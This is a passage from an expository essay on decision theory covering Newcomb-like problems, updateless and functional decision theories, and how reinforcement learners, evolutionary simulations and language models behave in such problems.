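would pay in town: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

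would not pay in town: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000

Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so by both CDT and EDT she should keep the money. If she knows beforehand that she will keep it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her behind. Arriving alive corresponds to seeing the full box.

Schwarz accepts that almost everyone who takes one transparent box ends up with a million dollars, and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still considers taking both boxes rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

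Soares and Fallenstein constructed a version, called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the agent's policy invites an attack. The researcher who can predict the trading program has written a virus that would cost him and the program at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the program can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

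When the demand arrives, CDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He doesn't attack a program that he foresees would refuse. Refusing can still be the better policy if it deters only some attacks. If a program that pays always gets attacked, a program that refuses loses less on average as long as its chance of being attacked is below two in three, since $150 million × 2/3 = $100 million.

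### Paying after the coin has landed

In these cases, an agent with the better policy usually sees some benefit from it. The traveller who would pay survives, and the program that would refuse blackmail is not blackmailed. In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees no such benefit when it has to choose. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns that the coin came up tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

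Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

refuse on tails: $0

After tails, an agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return. The coin would have landed tails whatever the agent's policy was, so the agent doesn't owe its present position to its willingness to pay. Its only reason to pay is the money it would have received if the coin had landed heads.

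Paying can be the better policy even when the predictor is quite unreliable. If the predictor is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike, the expected value before the toss is 5,000r − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − r) for refusing, so paying is better whenever r exceeds 0.505.

Planning several moves ahead doesn't solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues define a policy version of EDT that conditions on a whole plan for the future, but it first updates on what has happened so far. After seeing tails, it calculates that every plan that includes paying costs $100.

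### UDT as a procedure

Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, and soon revised it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the revised one, called UDT1.1, the program works as follows:

1. List every policy f that the program might be running. Each policy assigns an output to every possible input.
2. For each policy, compute EU(f), the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all the possible histories E.
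3. Keep the policy with the highest sum.
4. When an input arrives, look up the output that this policy assigns to it.

A history E records how a set of programs would run, and the set can include programs that describe the outside world. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the program implemented f. The first three steps don't use the input, so the program never revises its probabilities based on what it sees.

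In the original version, UDT1, the program takes its input first and then selects the single best output for that input, without updating on it. This can cause problems when runs of the same program have to coordinate. Suppose two runs receive the inputs "1" and "2", and win a prize only if one returns A and the other returns B. To choose an output for "1", UDT1 has to predict what it would return for "2". UDT1.1 can choose "A for 1, B for 2" as a single policy, and both runs will find the same policy if they break ties in the same way. However, UDT1.1 has many more options to compare. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 1,048,576 policies.

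In most problems, UDT1.1 acts just like a program that updates. Let P(x) be the prior probability of observing x, and V(x, a) the average payoff from doing a after observing x. If nobody predicts the program, then:

EU(f) = the sum over all x of P(x) × V(x, f(x))

Each term contains only one entry of the policy, so the best policy pairs each observation with the action that is best given that observation. Prediction breaks this separation in two ways. With transparent boxes, P(x) depends on the policy, because a program that would take both boxes rarely sees a full one. In counterfactual mugging, P(x) is always one half, but the payoff after heads depends on the policy's entry for tails. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a program that chooses policies can always choose the one an updating program would follow, but an updating program can't always follow the policy that the first program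 would choose.

UDT therefore settles what the program chooses, which is a policy, and from which beliefs it chooses, which are those it held before its observations. It doesn't settle what would happen under each policy. That information is all in M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister notes that Dai didn't explain in detail how it works. Suppose the author of M thinks that the mugger's forecast would be the same whatever policy the program ran, and gives probability q to a forecast of payment. Then the policies are worth:

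pay on tails: 0.5 × q × 10,000 − 50

refuse on tails: 0.5 × q × 10,000

With this M, the program does not pay. It still follows UDT and chooses from the prior, and only the account of dependence has changed.

### Drawing the map from causes

One could fill in M using only ordinary causation. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, does this in a theory called policy-based causal decision theory. Its graph of Newcomb's problem has a point for the agent's policy, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The agent then evaluates each action a by

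E(U | do(policy = a policy that takes a in this problem))

Barnett's proposal is close to the updateless CDT of MacDermott and colleagues. Barnett judges policies by their causal effects rather than as evidence because an agent that judged them as evidence would still give up smoking in the smoking lesion case.

The arrow from policy to prediction is easy to justify for a designer who writes the program before the scan. It is harder to justify for the program once it faces the boxes, because its present deliberation did not produce the code that the scanner read. Barnett replies that a policy is just a list of problems paired with actions, so an agent that is free to choose the action is also free to choose that entry in the list. On this view, an agent that one-boxes chooses to have been the kind of agent that one-boxes. A causalist will probably not accept this, since being free to choose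 today's action doesn't obviously give the agent influence over what a scanner found yesterday.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached the same verdict on Newcomb's problem in 2012 by treating the agent's decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction. His simplified graph has an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction, though he insists that causation never runs backwards in time.

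Cases with twins need a further assumption, because physically changing one program does not change its copy. Barnett reads the problem as stipulating that the twin uses whatever decision function the agent uses. This makes the two policies vary together, but only by building the dependence into the description of the problem.

The builder also has to decide how much a policy covers. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. The best overall plan is to register and then join, which gains $50. But the agent can't remember whether it registered, and gives probability p to having done so. Joining now is worth

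p × 50 − (1 − p) × 50 = 100p − 50

so it should join only if p is at least one half. An agent that simply carried out its part of the best overall plan would join even if it was nearly sure that it had never registered. Barnett avoids this by letting the policy cover only the decision at hand and treating the earlier registration as outside its control. This gives the right answer, but it means that someone has to decide which past actions a policy could have changed.

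### Programs that rewrite or bind themselves

A CDT program that expects to be predicted has a reason to partly abandon CDT. Suppose it can rewrite itself on Tuesday. One perfect predictor scanned it on Monday, another will scan it on Wednesday, and on Friday it will face a pair of boxes from each. Rewriting itself affects Wednesday's forecast but not Monday's, so it installs code that takes both boxes from the first predictor and only the opaque box from the second. The first predictor foresaw this and left its opaque box empty, so the program collects $1,001,000 in total, while a program that had always one-boxed would collect $2,000,000.

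Soares and Fallenstein found this pattern in CDT agents that rewrite themselves. The rewritten program keeps its dividing line permanently, even though the two pairs of boxes have the same payoffs.

Their Retro Blackmail problem shows how someone could exploit it. The blackmailer obtains the program's original source code, and the program can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If he can tell from the original code that the program will rewrite itself to refuse, he leaves it alone. But the program reasons that his forecast depends on a copy of its old code, which its rewrite can't affect. If that copy would not rewrite itself, the virus will be released anyway, and binding itself to refuse would cost the program $150 million instead of $100 million. If the copy would rewrite itself, there will be no virus and the program's own rewrite makes no difference. Soares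 and Fallenstein calculate that a program certain that the copy would not rewrite itself would pay $49 million to prevent its own repair.

Evaluating policies instead of actions solves ordinary Counterfactual Blackmail but not the retro version. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless form of CDT would still pay the retro blackmailer. To refuse, the program must treat the copy's decision as varying with its own, and choosing whole policies does not by itself give it a reason to do so. They therefore regard UDT as combining two separate ideas, policy selection and the logical effects of an algorithm's output.

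A program that can't rewrite itself might buy a contract that binds it. If it would otherwise take both transparent boxes, it should pay up to $799,100 before the scan for a contract that holds it to the best policy in the table. A UDT program doesn't need the contract if its M models the forecast as depending on its policy.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a similar argument by Ahmed against CDT. Two-boxers rely on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if they know of a specific alternative that would leave them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. The buyer who paid 20 cents to cancel a sale he could have refused seems to be an example of this violation.

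### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Philosophers were arguing about planning and binding oneself long before anyone proposed UDT. David Gauthier defended choosing whole policies in work published between 1986 and 1994, and Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for carrying out plans one has adopted. In 1984, Parfit used an example of an armed robbery, which he credits to Thomas Schelling, to argue that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

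A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family anyway, because they could report his car's number. The man has a drug that will make him briefly irrational, and he takes it. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was the man's best option, but what he does under its influence still looks irrational. Many causalists see one-boxing the same way.

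Barnett replies that if those acts belong to the best policy, they are rational too. The man needs the drug only because the robber can't read his policy. The drug convinces the robber that the man won't resume ordinary reasoning and write down the car's number once the danger has passed. According to Barnett's theory, the man should leave the number unrecorded even if he survives without taking the drug.

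If a program's code is open to inspection, it may not need any equivalent of the drug. That makes it easier for the program to bind itself to a policy, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the causalist never denied that the disposition is beneficial. The disagreement is about whether the merits of a policy justify the acts it produces. In the transparent-box problem, the one-boxer can see the $1,000 and leaves it behind, and it's difficult to find a premise both sides would accept that would show whether this is a mistake.

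Christopher Meacham came closest to UDT among these writers. He proposed in 2010 that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, and he considered it a regrettable feature of a decision theory if its followers would act otherwise. On his account, an agent picks one strategy for all its decision problems, the one that looks best given its initial credences, which are the beliefs it should have had before receiving any evidence. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why those beliefs should guide a decision now.

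### Which beliefs to choose from

The same question arises for UDT. In a textbook problem, the author supplies the payoffs and a prior on which the coin is fair and the predictor is reliable. A real program has to learn these things, which it can do only if its prior also allows for many other worlds. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* shows what can go wrong.

Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that the program will end up on Earth, where it will face one counterfactual mugging, and a 50% chance that it will end up in Lizard World. The lizards reward programs whose policy is to update on their observations in the ordinary way. If the reward is L, then before any observations:

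pay muggers on Earth: 0.5 × 4,950

refuse muggers on Earth: 0.5 × L

If L is above $4,950, the program refuses on Earth. It keeps refusing even after years there without evidence of lizards, because it never lowers the weight of Lizard World. An updating program would have learned that it lives on Earth. Making the lizards very improbable helps only if their reward is limited. If their probability were one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would still make the program refuse.

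Demski's other example makes the drawback more vivid. A mugger returns every week and asks for another $100, each time citing the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the mugger would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Judged from the prior, each weekly payment is as good a deal as the first, so UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has handed over $10,000 because of a heads result that never happened. Demski expects many readers to have doubts by then, and suggests that those who don't should imagine that the mugger uses a digit of a mathematical constant, which could never have been different, instead of a coin.

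One remedy is for the program to choose policies using beliefs that may lag behind its current ones but eventually include every observation. Demski calls this condition "Eventual Learning". If the lag is one year, the program pays the weekly mugger for 52 weeks and then stops. If the mugger can foresee this, the policy had an expected value of 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 before the toss, and it costs $5,200 on tails. With a new coin each week, the program could go on paying indefinitely. The problem does not specify how long the lag should be, and Demski does not firmly endorse the condition.

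One reply is that a program that plans to update later has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski answers that this assumes the program trusts its prior. He knows of no theorem showing that a UDT program would keep its own design, and he thinks a program with a broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance.

In the open-minded version of UDT, whether the program should update depends on whether its prior can be trusted. Suppose people want to give an AI their own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to what they consider a catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, rather than make trade-offs between the two forever. So the program should update when it learns which prior it ought to have been using, and stay updateless about things like the mugger's coin. Demski does not have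 an exact rule for telling these cases apart. He also considers letting the program's hypotheses bargain over the policy, to limit how much the policy could sacrifice under the other hypotheses for the sake of any one, but he leaves the details open.

The choice of utilities raises a similar difficulty. UDT's utility function covers whole histories, so the programmer must decide in advance how much weight it gives to runs of the program other than the one it later finds itself in. A program that gave weight only to the branch it found itself in would have no reason to pay the mugger after tails.

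### How much to compute before choosing

A program can also learn too much by thinking. It has to reason about the predictor to evaluate policies, and with enough computing power this reasoning may reveal the forecast. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2010) says that existing formal versions of UDT fail when the agent can simulate its predictor, because they have no concept of "stop thinking".

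One reader asked why UDT wouldn't one-box anyway, as it does when it can see into the boxes. cousin_it replied that the agent would find no proof that one-boxing leads to a one-boxing forecast. Such a proof would depend on the agent using only a small part of its computing power, and the agent doesn't know that it will. In the same discussion, Nesov preferred a version of the problem in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, so that whether it learns the forecast is part of its behaviour.

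Dai returned to that discussion in 2023 and explained that UDT1.1 ignores its observations but not the logical facts it works out, which include the forecast. The natural remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before working out such facts, but Dai said it was still an open problem how to do this without causing other trouble. If the agent stops computing too early, it can't work out what its policies would lead to.

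The 2010 discussion listed five open problems, and Dai judged that at least four were still open in 2023: the agent that simulates its predictor, a bargaining game in which a weak player can exploit a strong one by making a rigid demand, the general case of games between programs that know each other's code, and a puzzle about mixed populations.

In that last puzzle, a group of UDT programs play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. One of them mutates into a CDT program, and everyone knows that one has mutated but not which. With 100 programs and the payoffs used earlier, a UDT program still does best to cooperate, and averages (98 × 2 + 1 × 0)/99, or about 1.98. The CDT program defects against cooperators and always gets 3. If it became a UDT program, its score would fall to 2. Dai asks how anyone deciding whether to adopt UDT could know that they are not in the mutant's position, though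 he doesn't conclude that UDT is wrong.

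## Programs that learn from payoffs

Every program discussed so far needed someone to specify the consequences of its actions or policies, using a world program, a graph, a probability table or Dai's "mathematical intuition". A learning program could discover these consequences by choosing, collecting the payoff and adjusting. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that work this way, changing a program's behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. If such a program faced Newcomb's problem thousands of times, its builder might never have to specify how the choice and the prediction are connected.

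### What the predictor foresees

Suppose a learner keeps a running average of the payoff from each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. If the predictor foresees every choice, including the experimental ones, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000, so the learner one-boxes after trying each action once. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the averages approach $900,000 and $101,000, so the learner still one-boxes after a few more trials.

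Against the predictor that only reads the maker's name on the case, two-boxing averages $1,000 more, so the same learner takes both boxes. It correctly treats a real forecast differently from a label, without any theory of how they differ.

Early experiments are consistent with this. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran unmodified learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem and on the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned to take the action with the highest expected utility in both problems. Mayer and colleagues thought this might sometimes be undesirable, and suggested combining learning with techniques from causal decision theory.

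Now change the predictor. It can read the probability p with which the learner currently one-boxes, but it can't foresee the random draw that settles each choice. It fills the box with probability p before the draw. The average payoffs are then:

one-boxing: 1,000,000 × p

two-boxing: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p. At p = 0.5, one-boxing pays $500,000 on average and two-boxing pays $501,000, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing, which lowers p. At p = 0.01, the averages are $10,000 and $11,000, and the learner shifts further. It ends up two-boxing almost every time and earning about $1,000 a round, although every comparison it made was correct.

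The drift may be very slow. At p = 0.5 the contents of the box vary so much from round to round that the learner would need about 500,000 rounds of each action before the typical error in its comparison fell to $1,000.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) think that, for AI systems, a predictor of the probability of each choice is more realistic than a predictor of the choice itself. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can work out or estimate its probabilities.

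### Two slopes

Against the predictor that reads p, the learner's average payoff V is 1,000 + 999,000p, as it is for any program that randomises. The slope of V in p is +999,000, so raising p by 0.01 earns another $9,990 per round on average. A learner that kept adjusting p to increase V would reach p = 1 and collect the million every round.

Policy-gradient methods try to climb it. They estimate from experience how the average payoff changes with p, then move p in that direction. The standard estimate multiplies the payoff of each round by 1/p if the learner one-boxed and by −1/(1 − p) if it two-boxed, and averages the results:

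p × (1/p) × 1,000,000p − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = −1,000

So the estimate has the wrong sign, and more data won't correct it. Raising p replaces some two-boxing with one-boxing, which lowers V by $1,000 per unit of p, but it also fills more boxes, which raises V by $1,000,000 per unit. The standard estimate includes only the first effect because its derivation assumes that an action's payoff doesn't depend on how likely the learner was to take it. Most programs set p indirectly, through an internal parameter, but this multiplies the true and estimated slopes by the same factor, so their signs still differ.

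The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if the other player uses the learner's own policy but samples its move independently. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, a policy that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + p on average, so the true slope is +1. But in any single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so the standard estimate of the slope is −1 and the learner drifts towards defection.

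A search over whole policies avoids the error. The learner plays many rounds with p fixed at 0.4, then many more at 0.6. Its average payoffs approach $400,600 and $600,400, a difference of $199,800 for a change of 0.2 in p, so the slope is 999,000. This calculation uses no account of acausal dependence, since the learner sets p before the predictor reads it, and a higher p therefore causes the boxes to hold more money on average. The learner is repeating the designer's experiment, in which different programs were submitted to the scanner. But its builder has to make sure that the predictor reads each new value of p. If the predictor uses last month's code, the search finds a slope of −1,000, which is correct in that case.

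Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the difference between the effect of an act and the effect of a policy. Suppose a company tests two driving styles by having a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may well do better. Once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows that they yield, other drivers may cut in on them more often. Journeys then take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. To choose a policy, the company needs to know these effects, which the daily test doesn't measure.

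### Where value-based learners can settle

The learner with the running averages is a simple value-based learner, which estimates what each action is worth and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners in problems where payoffs depend on the policy as well as the action. They proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and it eventually almost always takes the action it estimates to be best, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable, in the strong sense, if no action would pay more than the ones it takes, given that the agent follows that policy.

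One-boxing is not ratifiable against the predictor that reads p, because a learner that always one-boxes always faces a full box and would get $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing is ratifiable, since it leaves the box empty and one-boxing would then pay nothing. Q-learning and SARSA, two of the most common algorithms, meet the accuracy condition if their learning rates are suitable, they never stop trying every action, and payoffs vary smoothly with the policy. Under these conditions, therefore, they can't settle on the policy that earns the most.

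Average payoffs can still favour one-boxing for a while. Suppose a learner spends 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and another 1,000 at p = 0.1, and averages over its whole history. Most of its one-boxing took place when most boxes were full, so one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. If the learner now moves to one-boxing and experiments rarely, the box is nearly always full when it does two-box, and two-boxing then pays $1,001,000. The average for two-boxing rises until it exceeds the average for one-boxing, and the learner switches to two-boxing.

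A learner that stops experimenting early enough can one-box forever. Bell and colleagues show that without endless exploration, only a weaker condition holds, namely that the actions a policy actually takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. The one-boxing learner earns a million a round because it never learns that taking both boxes would pay more.

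Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death can predict the agent's probability of choosing each city but not the city it will randomly pick, and fleeing carries no penalty. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that takes the action that looks best, except in a shrinking share of trials where it experiments, can never mix evenly between the cities, so its policy keeps changing.

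Other learners choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and over time they increasingly favor the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds of a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad as meeting him in Damascus. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three, and the learners reliably reached it if their preference for the highest estimates grew slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which these learners almost surely never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the three actions, and further learning moves the learner away from that mix whenever it gets close.

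They expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like, and they would still rather extend value-based learning methods, which already work well, than start again. They also mention methods that learn to predict the payoff of a whole policy. In principle, the results don't apply to these methods, though it was unclear how practical they would be.

### Who hands out the reward

So far the learner's reward has been the money in the boxes, but in practice an overseer, either a person or another program, often scores what the learner does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory then describes the learner's behavior, the one the learner uses to pursue a high score or the one the overseer uses to assign it.

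The answer depends on what the overseer bases the score on. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the overseer scores the agent by the money it actually receives. Then an agent that follows EDT one-boxes and an agent that follows CDT two-boxes, whatever decision theory the overseer holds.

Now suppose the money goes straight into an investment that the overseer can't inspect. She sees only which boxes the agent took, so she scores the choice by what she thinks it earned. If she reasons by EDT, she gives one-boxing 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one box. If she reasons by CDT and thinks the box is as likely full as empty, she gives one-boxing 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, so even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes.

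Once the agent has one-boxed, a causalist overseer agrees that it has probably earned about $900,000. But she has to enter a different figure, because an accurate one would train the agent to make what she considers the wrong choice.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and leaves open which theory describes real learning algorithms. But in his second case, if each action has a fixed score, the learner's reward for an action no longer depends on p, and the standard policy-gradient estimate is correct. An evidentialist overseer could therefore train a learner to one-box even against the predictor that reads p. The learner would not need a theory of dependence, because the overseer would have used hers to set the scores.

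### Models that keep their promises

Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows every mathematical fact, which leads to contradictions if its surroundings contain a description of the agent itself. The proof-searching and evidential programs also ran into this difficulty. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the assumption and judge an agent by how it treats hypotheses over a long series of decisions. Roughly, the agent must test every hypothesis that it could compute efficiently, and keep testing each one forever. It must follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

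If the predictor foresees every choice, the hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" is correct each time the agent tests it, and "take both and get $1,001,000" is wrong each time. The agent doesn't have to ask what would have happened if its own code had returned something else, so it avoids both spurious proofs and division by zero. The test results depend on the predictor, however. If it doesn't foresee the tests, and fills the box because the agent nearly always one-boxes, the two-box hypothesis is correct too.

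Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they play each other. In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about the range of outcomes that players can sustain over time.

Infra-Bayesian learning is a more cautious approach. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its models of the world and maximises expected payoff. It may come to give a high probability to a false model if none of its models is accurate, which is likely when the world contains the learner itself and other equally complex programs. An infra-Bayesian learner need not assign probabilities to all of its uncertainty. It keeps a set of models and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the set.

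Each model consists of a probability distribution over possible histories, a weight λ and a constant b. It values a policy at

λ × (average payoff over those histories) + b

When an observation rules out some histories, the learner adds to b what those histories would have contributed, instead of discarding it. With a single model, this adds the same constant to every plan still open, so their ranking stays the same. With several models, it can change which model gives the lowest figure. The adjustment is meant to keep the learner's later choices consistent with the plan it preferred at the start, which is also an aim of UDT.

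Proponents expect such a learner to one-box against a predictor that keeps foreseeing its choices. The partial model "if I take one box, it contains the million" is enough for this. It predicts a payoff of $1,000,000, and every round of one-boxing confirms the prediction. The learner therefore comes to model its choice as the cause of the money. This describes the predictor incorrectly, but no payoff the learner receives contradicts it.

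The same reasoning gives an answer to "agent simulates predictor", where an agent with more computing power than its predictor works out the forecast and loses the $1 million. If the learner allows for the possibility that running a program has side effects, it can learn the model "if I run nothing that needs much computation and take one box, the box is full", which predicts a payoff of $1 million. A detailed model of how the predictor responds to the learner's internal state predicts only $1,000, so the learner comes to favour using little computation and taking one box.

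One objection is that a learner that knows it is in the last round gains nothing from being predictable in future, so a good predictor will expect it to take both boxes. Proponents reply that a learner that starts out ignorant has to care about many later rounds, since otherwise it has no time to learn. They concede that the predictor that reads p is harder to handle, because the learner can't easily discover from its payoffs that the forecast follows its probabilities.

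Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their version of Newcomb's problem the visible box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability p and forecasts one-boxing with probability

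p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The average payoff then changes with p at the rate 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best whenever α is above 0.55, the break-even point Lewis's formula gives for these prizes. In averages over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

However, the agent had nothing to learn in this test, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model in which the forecast depends on the policy. The result confirms that an agent that compares whole policies will one-box if its model contains the right dependence. Aryal and colleagues also say that the method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but they give no figures for either.

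The worst-case rule would also have led to two-boxing if the agent's set had included a model in which the opaque box is always empty. The lowest payoff would then have been $0 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. The agent would have needed evidence to rule that model out.

The agent did learn in a different task, which involved no predictor. It chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that started with the right probabilities did equally well, while one that started with the belief that only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's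 caution led to a regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. These figures support worst-case planning in dangerous environments, but they aren't evidence that the agent could learn to one-box.

### Learning the arrows of the graph

The builder of an FDT program has to draw the arrows from the program's output to whatever depends on it. Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020) proposes letting the program learn them instead. The agent starts as CDT does, by cutting the arrows that lead into its decision. It then considers adding arrows from the decision to every other point in the graph, looks for the graph that best predicts what it has seen, and applies CDT's rule to that graph to choose an action. The method doesn't specify whether an added arrow represents a predictor or an influence running back in time.

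After one-boxing and two-boxing a few times, the agent learns that the graph with an arrow from its decision to the forecast predicts better, so it one-boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself, it learns that the two moves always match and cooperates, though it cannot represent the fact that the other player is a copy. Unlike a program whose fixed graph lacks the arrow, it has a chance to detect its mistake.

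Armstrong thinks the agent would also learn to refuse to pay in the termite dilemma. In this dilemma, a letter arrives only if the house is sound and the owner would pay, or if the house has termites and she would not. At first the agent has to seriously consider an arrow from its decision to the termites. Armstrong says that with enough experience, it will find that an arrow from its decision to the letter improves its predictions and the arrow to the termites doesn't.

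That may be harder than it sounds. In the rounds where a letter came, paying always goes with a sound house and refusing always goes with termites, so an arrow from the decision to the termites fits those rounds perfectly. To see that termites are equally common whether it pays or refuses, the agent also has to count the rounds without a letter. It made no decision in those, so it would need a record of what it would have done. The predictor that reads p causes a similar difficulty. While p stays the same, the agent's choices are unrelated to the forecasts, so it finds no arrow between them. It would find one only if the graph had a node for its policy.

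Armstrong's agent fails counterfactual mugging because it decides only when the coin lands tails, and no arrow from that decision can lead to a payment after heads. He suggests fixing this by replacing the decision with the policy. He also grants that the agent learns slowly. A builder can speed it up by giving it suitable priors about which graphs are likely when, for example, there is evidence of an accurate predictor. Armstrong thinks that with the right priors, the agent comes close to several of the acausal designs. The builder would then still be supplying much of the theory, as a prior that experience can correct.

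### Selection among whole programs

Evolution can also do the learning, by copying the programs with the highest payoffs. The simulations in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* use this method to compare FDT with CDT. The first simulation used 10,000 agents, divided equally among those that always defect (as CDT does), those that always cooperate, and those that follow FDT. Random pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time.

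An FDT agent works out that it should cooperate if the signal indicates FDT and defect otherwise. The expected payoffs in the first generation were:

| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FDT | 6.8 |
| Always defect (CDT) | 6.1 |
| Always cooperate | 3.1 |

In each generation, the simulation copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and changed the type of 0.1% at random. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed. FDT took over when the signal was accurate enough. It began to win at an accuracy of about 0.65; at 0.6 or less, it always defected and spread at the same rate as CDT. FDT also won when CDT started with about 90% of the population, but only with the random changes of type. Without them, CDT's share stayed at about 90%.

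A second simulation used Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent earns 9,910 on average and a CDT agent earns 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly. When the prizes and accuracies were random, FDT came to dominate in three of the first six runs.

Selection gets the slope right because each program keeps its policy for life and the predictor reads that policy. But the FDT agents didn't learn FDT, since the programmer had written its rule into them. A much simpler program would have spread equally well if it had the signal and one instruction to cooperate whenever the signal indicated its own type. The simulations therefore support the policies that FDT recommends, but can't show that a program has to reason about logical dependence to arrive at them. The population also contained no defectors that reliably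 gave off the FDT signal. Such defectors would have earned 10 from every FDT agent they met.

### What language models answer

Large language models learned about Newcomb's problem mostly from text, so their answers may reflect what people have written about predictors more than any payoff. Caspar Oesterheld and others first reported in 2025 that more capable models express attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes this trend, and Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

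Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma between similar players. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten answers at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.

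The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. Some models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move and used it to compute an expected value, as EDT prescribes. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, and chose the dominant move even when the score was 100%. Both of the old arguments about Newcomb's problem appear in current models' reasoning, and the choice between them seems to vary by model.

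It is less clear that the answers reflect a stable decision theory. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the same comparison was expressed as a difference between the players. The choices had no consequences for the models, so the test shows how they reason about such a game when asked, but not what they would learn from playing it for reward.

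### Where practice runs out

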